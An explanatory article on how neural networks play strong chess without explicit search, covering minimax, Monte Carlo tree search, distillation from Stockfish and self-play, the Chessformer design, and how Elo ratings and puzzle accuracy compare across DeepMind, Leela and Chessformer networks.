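# Strong Game Play by Neural Networks Without Explicit Search

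## What search, evaluation and amortization mean

For most of the history of computer chess, programs chose moves by search. They generated the positions that could arise over the next several moves, scored them and compared the results. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks that play at the strength of a human master or better with almost none of this work. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. Some of these chess networks need a single forward pass to choose a move, and others need one for each legal move. They raise the question of how far trained recognition can replace planning against an opponent.

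### Minimax and the size of the tree

Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so with best play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) pointed out that two players of unlimited intellect would know the result before the first move. All other players have to estimate. An evaluation function does this by giving a position a number for how good it is for one side. Shannon's rough version counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for factors such as mobility and weak pawns.

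Minimax is the rule for combining these numbers when two players with opposite aims take turns. Suppose that material is level and White has two moves to choose from. Move A sets a trap. If Black falls into it, White wins a knight (+3), but if Black replies correctly, White loses a rook (-5). Move B is quiet. One reply lets White win a pawn (+1), and the other keeps material level (0). Black picks the reply with the smallest number, so A is worth min(+3, -5) = -5 and B is worth min(+1, 0) = 0. White plays B because its value is larger, even though the largest number on the tree, +3, comes after A. On a deeper tree, the same calculation runs backward from the far end, with a minimum at each of Black's turns and a maximum at each of White's. The principal variation is the line that results when both sides choose this way.

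A program that carried this out to the end of every possible game would play perfectly. No program can, because there are too many possible games. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and Shannon estimated that a game of 40 moves by each side has 10^120 variations. A machine that checked one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives 197,281 legal ways to play just the first two moves on each side, even though the rooks, bishops, queens and kings cannot move in the starting position.

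Engines therefore stop searching at some position and apply the evaluation function there. The choice of position matters a good deal, because halfway through a trade of queens one side is a queen ahead for exactly one turn, and counting material at that moment is no guide to who is better. Shannon concluded that such evaluations only work in quiet positions. Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, follows this principle. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its 2016 version, which plays out pending captures and checks in a "quiescence search" before evaluating. It also uses alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the answer. In the example above, a program that has already scored B as 0 can drop A as soon as it finds the -5 reply, however many other replies Black has.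 Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second in this way. Newer versions use a small neural network for the evaluation, but the search around it is much the same.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced, examined only 80 thousand positions a second and still beat that Stockfish in a 100-game match without losing a game. It needed so few because a neural network guided its search. A policy network gives a probability for each legal move, and a value network predicts the game's result, from -1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero uses a single network for both.

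The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). For each move in the tree, the program stores the visit count N, the total value W collected so far, the mean value Q = W/N, and the policy probability P (*AlphaViT*, 2024). Each round, or simulation, has three steps.

1. Selection. From the current position the program walks down the tree, at each position taking the move with the highest Q + U, until it comes to a position it has not yet evaluated. In the form that *Chess AI* (2021) gives, U = C × P × √(visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + N), where C sets how much the program explores.
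2. Expansion and evaluation. The network runs once on the new position. Its policy output supplies P for the legal moves there, and its value output supplies an estimate of the result.
3. Backup. The program adds one visit and the new value to every move along the path, changing the sign at alternate turns because a gain for one player is a loss for the other.

In a made-up example, the policy network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. After 16 simulations, A has 12 visits and a mean value of -0.1, while B has 4 visits and a mean value of +0.1. With C = 1, A scores -0.1 + 0.6 × 4/13, or about 0.08, and B scores 0.1 + 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.42, so the next simulation goes to B. If the value network then returns +0.2, B's total rises from 0.4 to 0.6 over 5 visits, and its mean rises to 0.12. The search is now shifting toward B, although the policy network favored A. When the budget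 of simulations runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The policy network determines which branches the program tries first, and the value network lets it evaluate them without playing to the end of the game. The older alternative, which *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) mentions alongside the value network, is to finish the game with random moves and record who won. The search averages these results, and the average gradually approaches the minimax value because, at Black's turns, the selection rule favors the replies that are best for Black and so visits them more often.

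### Amortization and distillation

A search program does all this afresh at nearly every move. Amortization means doing a computation during training so that a network can later approximate its result with much less work. The word comes from bookkeeping, where a firm spreads one large cost over the years in which it benefits. Here, the computation consists of many searches run in advance, and the trained network can then produce an answer in one or a few passes.

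Shannon considered the extreme case, a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every possible position, and dismissed it because there are roughly 10^43 positions. A network is a compressed, fallible substitute for that dictionary. It has to generalize rather than look up stored moves, because virtually every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) make this point about their own chess network at DeepMind in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

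The usual method of amortization is distillation, which means training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower one, the teacher. Distillation amortizes search when the teacher is a search program, such as Stockfish in the work of Ruoss and colleagues. In AlphaZero and its open-source re-creation, Leela Chess Zero, the teacher is the network's own search. MCTS usually finds better moves than the bare policy network would, and training pushes the policy toward the distribution of MCTS visits. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the play of the search-assisted network is "distilled back into that model". Distillation doesn't always involve search, since a small network can also learn from a large one without either one using search.

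In principle, a network could make all search unnecessary. Shannon gives the example of Nim, a game of removing matches from piles, in which a short calculation on the pile sizes shows whether a position is won or lost. A machine with such an exact evaluation function only needs to try each of its moves once and choose the one with the best score, without considering any replies. Nobody knows such a function for chess, and Shannon doubted that a simple one exists. He thought combinations, meaning forced sequences of captures and threats, were better handled by working through the specific variations. A network that plays well without search must also choose good moves in positions with such combinations, using a fixed amount of arithmetic.

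### Four ways of choosing a move

Using one policy pass to choose a move takes the least compute. The network runs once on the position, and the program plays the legal move with the highest probability.

A value network takes one pass per legal move. The program can make each move in turn, have the network score the resulting position, and choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Or it can give the network the current position with each candidate move and choose the move with the highest score. In the example above, the network would have to score A near -5 before the opponent has replied and the rook is lost. Monroe and colleagues calculate that their largest network uses 7.6 billion arithmetic operations to choose a move by policy and 152 billion to choose one by value, assuming a deliberately low 20 legal moves per position.

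Stockfish and AlphaZero use deeper explicit search. A program outside the network generates future positions, including the opponent's replies, evaluates them and compares the results before choosing a move.

The last way is written reasoning, also called chain of thought, in which a language model produces text before it answers. Each additional word or word fragment takes another forward pass, and the model takes its own earlier text as input, so the number of layers no longer limits the computation behind a move. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write out a whole tree of possible continuations and then a final choice. They call this internal search, to distinguish it from external search, in which an MCTS program calls the model. By contrast, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025)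 note in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that a sampled chain of thought is a single path, with nothing like the backup step of MCTS to correct it. A language model that has to answer without writing any reasoning first makes a one-shot choice, which is the closest it comes to a policy pass.

The literature applies the word "searchless" to both the policy pass and the value pass per move. Monroe and colleagues define the searchless setting as choosing moves "directly without tree search" and include both kinds of player. Lc0 (2024), the Leela project's comparison of its own networks with DeepMind's, also describes value-network play on puzzles as "without search". Miłosz and colleagues extend the term slightly to cover fixed and shallow decoding procedures that replace tree search, but they do not list written reasoning.

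Running a value network once for each legal move is a borderline case of play without search. In 1950 Shannon described trying every legal move, scoring the results and keeping the best as a strategy "operating one move deep", which is the shallowest possible search. Miłosz and colleagues accordingly call the DeepMind network a "depth-one move selector". Schultz and colleagues note that something outside the network also has to list the legal moves and query them one by one. But the procedure never generates an opponent's reply and passes no values back up a tree. In the version that Ruoss and colleagues used for their main results, the program does not even construct the next position, because the move is part of the network's input. The label "without explicit search" is therefore defensible, but results for value players and policy players should be kept separate, because a value player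 uses about twenty times as much computation as a policy player with a network of the same size.

### Ratings, puzzles and the counting of moves

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1+10^(-d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Equal players expect 50%. A player 100 points higher expects 64%, and one 400 points higher expects 91%. Ruoss and colleagues measured a gap of 566 points between Leela Chess Zero with search and its policy network alone. For the weaker side d = -566, so the expected score is 1/(1+10^1.415), or about 4%: four points from a hundred games, whether from four wins or eight draws. The formula is a model and real matches stray from it. In one match that Miłosz and colleagues report, the player rated 258 points lower won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730. That is a score of 22%,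 where the formula gives 18%.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no prediction, and the ratings of two groups that never play each other have no common reference point. Monroe and colleagues therefore fixed their scale by giving one of the DeepMind networks the rating that Ruoss and colleagues had published for it.

The other common measure is accuracy on puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. A puzzle is a position with one line of play from which any departure by the solver is significantly worse. The puzzle supplies the opponent's replies, and accuracy is the share of puzzles in which the solver finds all of their own moves. A network that gets each move right 95% of the time, independently, solves only 86% of puzzles that need three moves. Ruoss and colleagues require the exact solution, while Sandmann and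 colleagues also accept a different route to checkmate. Each puzzle also has a rating based on how often people solve it, so a high rating means the puzzle is hard for humans, not necessarily that the winning line is long.

Researchers also count moves in two ways. Sandmann and colleagues, who look for traces of future moves inside a network, count each player's turn as a move, so the "third move" of a solution is the solver's second, after one reply by the opponent. In "mate in N", N is the number of moves the solver makes. A mate in two therefore ends on the third move by Sandmann and colleagues' count, and a mate in five ends on the ninth.

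## How a search is compiled into a network

The strongest searchless chess networks come from two training methods. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind ran Stockfish on hundreds of millions of positions from human games and trained a network to reproduce its evaluations. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero train their networks on the results of searches guided by those same networks, without an outside teacher. Both methods require an enormous number of searches in advance, but they differ in what the network learns to copy and in whether the search it learns from improves during training.

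### Labeling positions with Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million Lichess games from February 2023. After they removed duplicates, about 530 million positions remained. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days, or about 24 years. The dataset, ChessBench, is public.

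Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted these scores into an estimated chance of winning with a formula from Lichess:

win % = 100/(1 + exp(-0.00368208 × centipawns)).

An advantage of 100 centipawns gives 59%, 300 gives 75% and 900, roughly a queen, gives 96%. The curve flattens toward the ends, so the first extra pawn adds nine percentage points, while another pawn when already a queen ahead adds only one. In the earlier trap example, move A was worth -5 pawns and move B was worth 0, which become 14% and 50%. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves instead of centipawns, and Ruoss and colleagues set these cases all to 100%. A mate in two therefore gets the same label as a mate in ten, and the trained network sometimes plays aimlessly in positions that it has already won.

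Ruoss and colleagues then turned the percentages into categories by cutting the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 points wide. They trained the network to give a probability for each bin. A score of 59.1% falls in the 76th bin. An ordinary classification loss would penalize a guess of the 77th bin as much as a guess of the first, so they spread each label over the neighboring bins with a narrow bell curve. To get a single number, the program averages the bins' values, weighted by the network's probabilities.

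The network is a transformer, the type used in language models. Its input is a list of tokens, mostly the 77 characters of a text string that gives the contents of the 64 squares, the side to move, castling rights and a few counters. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token take in information from the others. The largest network has 16 layers and 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. It went through the 15.3 billion examples 2.67 times during training.

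### What the student should predict

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets, and each one leads to a different way of choosing a move.

- An action-value is Stockfish's score for one move in one position. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted value.
- A state-value is Stockfish's score for the position itself. The program plays the move whose resulting position has the lowest predicted value for the opponent.
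- The best move is simply the one that Stockfish scored highest. The network gives a probability for each of the 1,968 moves that the notation can express, and the program plays the most probable legal one. Researchers call this behavioral cloning, and it produces a policy network.

Ruoss and colleagues compared them with an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient of a system and retrains it. They used a 9-million-parameter network and the positions from 1 million games. The Elo figures in the table come from matches among the three networks, with the best-move network's rating set to zero.

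| Target | Training examples | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | 55 million | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 55 million | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Networks trained on action-values perform best, but their lead over networks trained on state-values seems to come from having more data. A position has only one state-value but about 30 action-values, so the same games yield about 30 times as many examples. When Ruoss and colleagues gave every network 40 million examples, this lead disappeared. Action-values also take far more computation to produce, since Stockfish has to search once for every legal move.

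The best-move network stayed about 250 points behind, which means an expected score of roughly 19% against either of the others. Ruoss and colleagues suspected the label carries too little information, because it doesn't show whether the second-best move was almost as good or lost the queen. They expected that training on Stockfish's whole distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but did not test this.

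The ranking may also depend on the amount of data. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained all three kinds of network with 7 million parameters, as baselines for a different design. When they increased the training data from 10,000 to 100,000 games, puzzle accuracy rose from 13% to 24% for action-values, from 12% to 17% for state-values, and from 4% to 21% for best moves. The best-move network overtook the state-value network and was also 389 Elo points stronger in play. Each of these two networks had only 6.6 million examples, so state-values may need more data to work well. In both studies, action-values did best when the number of games was equal.

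An action-value network doesn't learn which moves are legal, because its training data includes Stockfish scores only for legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues let it choose among all 1,968 moves, it chose a legal one in 0.5% of test positions. The best-move network chose a legal move 99.5% of the time. During play, a separate program gives both networks the list of legal moves.

### Data, size and the strength of the teacher

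More data and larger networks both helped. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, getting better on the training positions and worse on new ones. Overfitting disappeared with 100,000 games. On the full dataset, puzzle accuracy was 88.9% for the network with 9 million parameters, 94.5% for 136 million and 95.4% for 270 million. Doubling the size from 136 million to 270 million removed about a sixth of the remaining errors.

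Depth had a large effect too. Ruoss and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed by making the layers narrower as they added more. The network with two layers solved 55% of puzzles, the one with eight solved 80%, the one with sixteen 81% and the one with thirty-two 80%. The four-layer network solved only 41%. Nobody has explained this drop, but it suggests that single training runs at this scale are noisy.

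A better teacher, by contrast, made no visible difference. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 seconds per move instead of 0.05, the student's puzzle accuracy stayed between 83% and 85%. These tests used 1,000 puzzles, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. The same is true of most of their comparisons of loss functions and numbers of bins. At least for a network of 9 million parameters, the limit seems to be how well the student can learn to reproduce the teacher's evaluations. Even the largest network solved fewer puzzles than the 50-millisecond Stockfish that labeled its data, which solved 99.8%.

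### Why memorization cannot explain the play

To check whether a network with 270 million parameters and 15.3 billion training examples had memorized the answers, Ruoss and colleagues measured how many test positions also occurred in training. The share was 14.7% for positions from 1,000 new games and 1.33% for the puzzles. Most of the overlap in the games came from the first few moves, where players follow popular openings. Even if the network solved every overlapping puzzle from memory, it must have solved about 95% of the others to reach its overall score of 95.4%. The 1.33% also counts only each puzzle's first position, and a network that had memorized the right first move would still have to find the rest.

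Rote learning would be easiest in the opening, since the same positions come up in millions of games. Ruoss and colleagues limited this repetition by removing duplicates, so the starting position counted for no more than any other, and training went through each example fewer than three times on average. They also trained a network on data that repeated common openings as often as people play them. The repetition made the network much worse at unfamiliar positions. Its puzzle accuracy was 50%, against 83% with every position weighted equally.

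This evidence rules out a lookup table of exact positions. Because the check counts only exact matches, the network could still be blending the scores of similar positions from training. Blending would work poorly in many puzzles, though, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network has acquired an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. This is a fair description of its outputs, but the overlap figures cannot show whether anything inside the network resembles a search.

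### Learning from the network's own search

AlphaZero began with random parameters and no example games to learn from. In the version Silver and colleagues describe, the program played against itself and ran 800 MCTS simulations before each move. It then picked a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. At the start of each search, the program added random noise to the policy probabilities so that the search sometimes tried moves the network would have ignored.

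Each position in a finished game gives two training targets. One is π, the share of the visits that went to each move. The other is z, the result of the game: +1, 0 or -1. Training changes the parameters θ so as to reduce

loss = (z - v)² - Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here v is the result the network predicted and p(a) is the probability it gave to move a. The first term is smallest when v equals the actual result, and the second, called cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy matches the visit shares. The third penalizes large parameters.

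In the earlier MCTS example, the policy gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and the search was shifting toward B. Suppose the search ends with 200 visits to A and 600 to B, so the target is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The cross-entropy term is then 0.81 for the old policy and would be 0.56 for a policy that matched the target. Training moves the policy toward the target, so in the next similar position it will favor B before any search begins.

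This only helps if the visit shares are better than the policy that guided the search. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that they usually are because the search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest estimated values, which improves on the policy as long as those estimates are accurate enough. The estimates are worthless at first, but the program scores checkmates and draws by the rules of chess, so even a search with an untrained network can recognize a mate one or two moves ahead. Real game results also keep correcting the value output.

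The loop then compresses search into the network repeatedly. Once the network recognizes positions one move from mate, a search can stop at such a position and evaluate it correctly with a single forward pass. The same 800 simulations now produce results that would otherwise have required a deeper tree. Training compresses those results into the network too, and the next search builds on them. By the end, a single pass may draw on the results of many generations of searches. Ruoss and colleagues' network, by comparison, went through this compression once, with a fixed teacher.

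Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, measured both halves of one such cycle in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The expert was a plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move and random playouts. The apprentice, which used no search, ended up about level with it, winning 87 of 162 games. When the apprentice was then used to guide the search, the guided version won 97% of its games against the plain one. Doubling the plain version's simulations had raised its score only to 56%.

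That apprentice caught up with a fairly weak teacher. In chess, where the network already guides the search that it learns from, the bare policy of Leela Chess Zero remains hundreds of rating points behind the search. Anthony and colleagues point out that progress depends on how far the search improves on the network and how much of that improvement the next network captures. Training can therefore keep improving the network even if each version falls short of the search that taught it.

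Most of the computation goes into playing the games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to generate 44 million chess games and only 64 to train the network on them. The Leela project has since found a way to train its large networks with less computation. Monroe and colleagues took games from a run that had already leveled off in strength, in which a network of 100 million parameters searched about 600 positions per move, and trained a new network of 191 million parameters on this fixed collection. The new network became stronger than the one that had produced the games. In preliminary tests, games by convolutional networks, an older design, worked as well as games by transformers, so the teacher's strength seems to matter more than its architecture. The Leela network studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) also learned from the searches of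 an earlier model. These released networks were thus trained by ordinary distillation, from a teacher that had itself been trained through repeated rounds of self-play and training.

### What visit counts teach and what they leave out

Visit counts carry more information than the name of the best move. Miłosz and colleagues explain that MCTS keeps returning to any move with a substantial policy probability until it has examined that move enough. The visits therefore spread over several moves when several are reasonable, and concentrate on one when the search strongly favors it. Anthony and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by training one Hex network on only the expert's chosen moves and another on the visit shares. The networks predicted the expert's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one that learned visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, give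 or take 13. Presumably, more of its errors were between moves of similar quality. This result supports the suspicion of Ruoss and colleagues about best-move labels, although 50 points in Hex is only a fifth of the gap they found in chess.

Training a network to imitate a search differs from training it to play well without one, and Miłosz and colleagues describe two mismatches. First, the visit shares are a noisy guide to the move that gives a player without search the best chances, because some visits reflect exploration and because the search could rely on finding the right follow-up. Second, the training positions come from games between players with search, and a weaker player without it will get into positions that such games seldom reach. Anthony and colleagues addressed the second mismatch by letting the apprentice play and using the expert to label the positions that arose. Three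 more batches of 100,000 positions gained 120 Elo points, though part of that gain must come from having more data. Miłosz and colleagues instead fine-tuned a Leela network on games it played against itself without search.

### Fitting the network to the board

A network's design affects how much of a search it can reproduce. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighboring squares. Silver and colleagues noted that this suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. With the usual three-by-three window, each layer carries information only one square, so information from one corner needs seven layers to reach the opposite corner. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a basic convolutional network on their own data, it solved 17% of puzzles, against 83% for the transformer. However, they hadn't tuned it, and AlphaZero's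 convolutional value network solved 82%, so the low score is due more to that setup than to a limit of convolution.

Attention connects any two squares within one layer, but it has no built-in information about where the squares are. Designers supply this through a position encoding. Many encodings from language processing are designed for tokens that form a line, where nearby ones matter most. On a chessboard written out as a line, a1 and h8 are as far apart as possible, yet a bishop can travel between them in one move. Monroe and colleagues criticize the DeepMind network for using an encoding of this type, but Ruoss and colleagues report that they used learned encodings. Learned encodings have no built-in preference for nearby tokens, but the network must learn the geometry of the board from examples.

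Chessformer, the design of Monroe and colleagues, builds in more of that geometry. It has three main features.

The network has one token for each of the 64 squares. Each token records which piece, if any, is on its square now and which was there in each of the last seven positions, from the viewpoint of the side to move. A square keeps the same token in every position, so information about it is always in the same place in the network.

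The position encoding, called geometric attention bias, changes with the position on the board. In ordinary attention, square i computes a score for every square j from the contents of the two tokens, and the scores determine how much information flows from j to i. Chessformer adds a second number to each score:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j)/√d + b_ij.

The vectors q_i and k_j come from the two tokens, and d is their length. The network computes the biases b_ij by compressing the whole board into a short list of numbers and using them to mix a set of learned templates, each a 64-by-64 table with one entry for every pair of squares. The Leela network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* has a similar component called "smolgen". Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1. The ordinary scores pick out important pieces all over the board, the biases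 pick out the squares a rook's move away, and their sum points to a pinned black knight on c5. The biases also change with the position. One set covers many kinds of movement early in the game and mainly king moves in the endgame.

The policy output represents a move as a starting square and a destination square. The network computes two vectors for each square, one for each role, and scores each of the 64 × 64 pairs by how well the starting vector matches the destination vector. Pawn promotions need a small addition because the player also chooses the new piece.

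Monroe and colleagues trained small networks on the same Leela data with three position encodings to measure what the encoding contributes. The absolute encoding adds a learned vector to each square. The relative encoding adds a fixed bias for each combination of horizontal and vertical distance.

| Encoding | Parameters | Operations per pass | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.67 million | 210 million | 61.0% | 0 |
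| Relative | 3.67 million | 210 million | 63.2% | +40 |
| Geometric bias | 4.01 million | 228 million | 64.2% | +83 |
| Geometric bias, smaller network | 2.51 million | 131 million | 61.5% | -4 |

The Elo figures have a margin of 18 points either way and the puzzle figures a margin of one point, so the ranking is more certain for play than for puzzles. The network with the geometric bias is slightly larger than the others, but its size is unlikely to explain its lead, because a network with about 60% of the computation (last row) did as well as the one with the absolute encoding.

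Similar evidence comes from an earlier version of the design. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) used an encoding that learns separate vectors for each pair of squares. It raised the policy's accuracy on held-out games from 57.4% with the absolute encoding to 59.3%, while doubling the size of the network added about 1.5 points. In the paper's largest network, most attention patterns followed the movement of a particular piece.

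At full size, the Chessformer policy with 191 million parameters solved 93.5% of puzzles with one forward pass. A convolutional Leela policy with 195 million parameters solved 82.1% and needed 1.6 times as many operations. The two networks were not trained as a controlled pair, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

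## How strong the networks are without search

DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network is rated 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess and 2299 in games against other programs. The two ratings are on different scales. On a single scale, a gap that large would mean that the lower-rated player scores about 3% against the higher-rated one, but here both ratings belong to the same network. Judging whether it plays like a grandmaster requires knowing how each rating was measured.

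### How DeepMind measured its network

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, the first version of the paper by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), reported both ratings. For the higher one, the network played on Lichess as a bot that accepted challenges only from people. It played 174 games of blitz, in which each side has a few minutes for the whole game. For the lower one, the bot also accepted challenges from other bots and played 228 games, fewer than 4.5% of them against people.

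They also held a tournament among programs, with 400 games between every pair. They anchored the tournament's rating scale by assigning the large network 2299, its Lichess rating against bots, so its tournament rating doesn't independently confirm its Lichess rating.

On this scale, DeepMind's smaller networks reached 2007 (9 million parameters) and 2224 (136 million). AlphaZero's network reached 1620 when it chose moves by policy and 1853 by value, compared with 2502 with its usual search. Stockfish reached 2706 with 50 milliseconds per legal move, the same time it had used to label the training data. That is 407 points above DeepMind's largest network, which would score about 9% against Stockfish. The largest network would score about 93% against AlphaZero's value network, although that network is only a tenth of its size.

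On the 10,000 Lichess puzzles, the large network's accuracy was 95.4% in the final version of the paper and 93.5% in the first. Monroe and colleagues got 94.2% when they ran the released network themselves, so a difference of one percentage point between two papers means little.

### Why the two ratings differ

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the 596-point gap. First, people tend to resign when they are losing badly, while bots play on and sometimes draw. Second, people and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

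Stockfish's rating is good evidence that bots and humans are rated on different scales. On Lichess it reached only 2713 against bots, at about 1.5 seconds per move. Panickssery (2024), in *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Magnus Carlsen's best Lichess rating is 500 points above his best official tournament rating, which would put his Lichess rating near 3400. If both ratings were on one scale, Carlsen would beat Stockfish in nearly every game, but no human has been a match for the top engines for many years. A rating of 2713 among bots must therefore mean much greater strength than 2713 among people, and this difference alone could account for most of the gap.

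The network's style probably contributes too. Ruoss and colleagues recruited players of National Master level and above to study its games. The masters said it plays aggressively, often gives up material for long-term gains, and prefers moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even when they are not objectively best. In one game it sacrificed a piece to expose the enemy king. Stockfish evaluated the sacrifice as unsound, but the human opponent failed to find the precise moves needed to gain an advantage and blundered six moves later.

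Bots find such refutations more often. In most of the games the network lost to them, a single tactical blunder decided the result. In one game, the network took a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White answered by pushing a pawn from g3 to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the white queen to capture it. An engine needs to look only two moves ahead for each side to see this. The network had to recognize the danger from the position before the capture, and it didn't. Nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to such mistakes and how much to the separate scales.

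### Repetition, won positions and the use of Stockfish

Two flaws appear only in whole games. The first concerns the rule that a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network's input doesn't include earlier positions, so it can't detect that a winning move would repeat a position for the third time. Ruoss and colleagues added a check outside the network that sets a move's value to 50%, the value of a draw, if the move would complete a threefold repetition. The check works only one move ahead, so the network still can't detect that an opponent is about to force a repetition. Panickssery considers the flaw minor, arguing that someone could play at grandmaster level without knowing the rule as long as opponents didn't exploit it.

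The other flaw is aimless play in won positions, which comes from giving every forced mate the same label. In a game against a person rated 2145, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three with one knight check but played another that led to mate in five. A slower mate is harmless by itself, but the network has no record of the plan it was following, so on the next move it may start a different one. Prolonging the game this way gives it more chances to blunder, and it sometimes drew or even lost from overwhelming positions.

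To work around this, the program checks with Stockfish when the network gives all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%. If Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest.

The player that earned the Lichess ratings therefore used search in some positions. The exception is narrow, because Stockfish chooses only among moves that the network already rates as winning. But turning a won position into a win is part of playing strength, and the workaround must have prevented some draws. The size of the effect is unknown because the paper gives no rating without the workaround. It should matter less for the 2895 rating than for the 2299 rating, since people often resign before the finish. Ruoss and colleagues describe the workaround only for games, so the puzzle results were presumably not affected by it.

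This flaw also probably does not show a need for search. Labels that scored faster mates higher might have taught the network to finish games on its own, though Ruoss and colleagues did not try this.

### Chessformer in the same test

Monroe and colleagues copied DeepMind's tournament method almost exactly to rate their own networks. They played 200 games between each pair of players and again fixed the large DeepMind network's rating at 2299. The Elo ratings have error margins of ±36 to ±42 points.

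| Player | Passes per move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 1 | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, value | one per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| DeepMind, 9 million parameters | one per legal move | 2044 | 86.2% | 14.2 billion |
| DeepMind, 136 million | one per legal move | 2257 | 92.7% | 215 billion |
| DeepMind, 270 million | one per legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
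| Older Leela network, policy | 1 | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Older Leela network, value | one per legal move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

With a single pass, Chessformer is 75 points ahead of the large DeepMind network, for an expected score of 61%, and uses 56 times less computation. With one value pass per legal move, its lead is 167 points, or an expected score of 72%. It is also well ahead of the older, convolutional Leela network. Because the scale depends on DeepMind's games against bots, Chessformer's rating of 2466 does not directly measure how it would do against people.

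An earlier test supports the comparison with DeepMind. Monroe and Chalmers had a 243-million-parameter version play 1,000 games in each mode against the large DeepMind network. It rated 2347 by policy and 2385 by value, give or take 10 points. The single-pass player was ahead in both tests. Trying every legal move added 38 points in the earlier test, 92 in the later one, 72 for the older Leela network and 233 for AlphaZero's. The size of this gain may depend on how good the policy already is, but these networks differ in too many ways to be sure.

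Single-pass play can improve a little further. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned Leela networks on games played without search, and the best one gained about 17 points (±8). It scored 52% against the original in a 1,000-game match. They warn that part of the gain is luck, because they picked the best result from many training settings.

Monroe and Chalmers also give examples in which a single pass evaluates a position more accurately than a long search. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. Their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its own side as ahead by the equivalent of seven pawns. Its evaluation remained above three pawns for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a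 draw. The researchers chose this example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such positions arise. It is the reverse of the bishop blunder, because a fortress holds however many moves the attacker tries. Looking further ahead therefore helps little, while a network can learn to recognize the pattern.

### Puzzle accuracy and playing strength

The first version of the DeepMind paper described its network as, to the researchers' knowledge, "currently the strongest chess engine without explicit search", but did not test any Leela network. Two weeks later, the Leela team published a comparison on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. The newest Leela networks solved clearly more of them than DeepMind's when both chose moves by value. The best Leela network, BT4, was more accurate with a single policy pass than DeepMind's network was with one pass per legal move.

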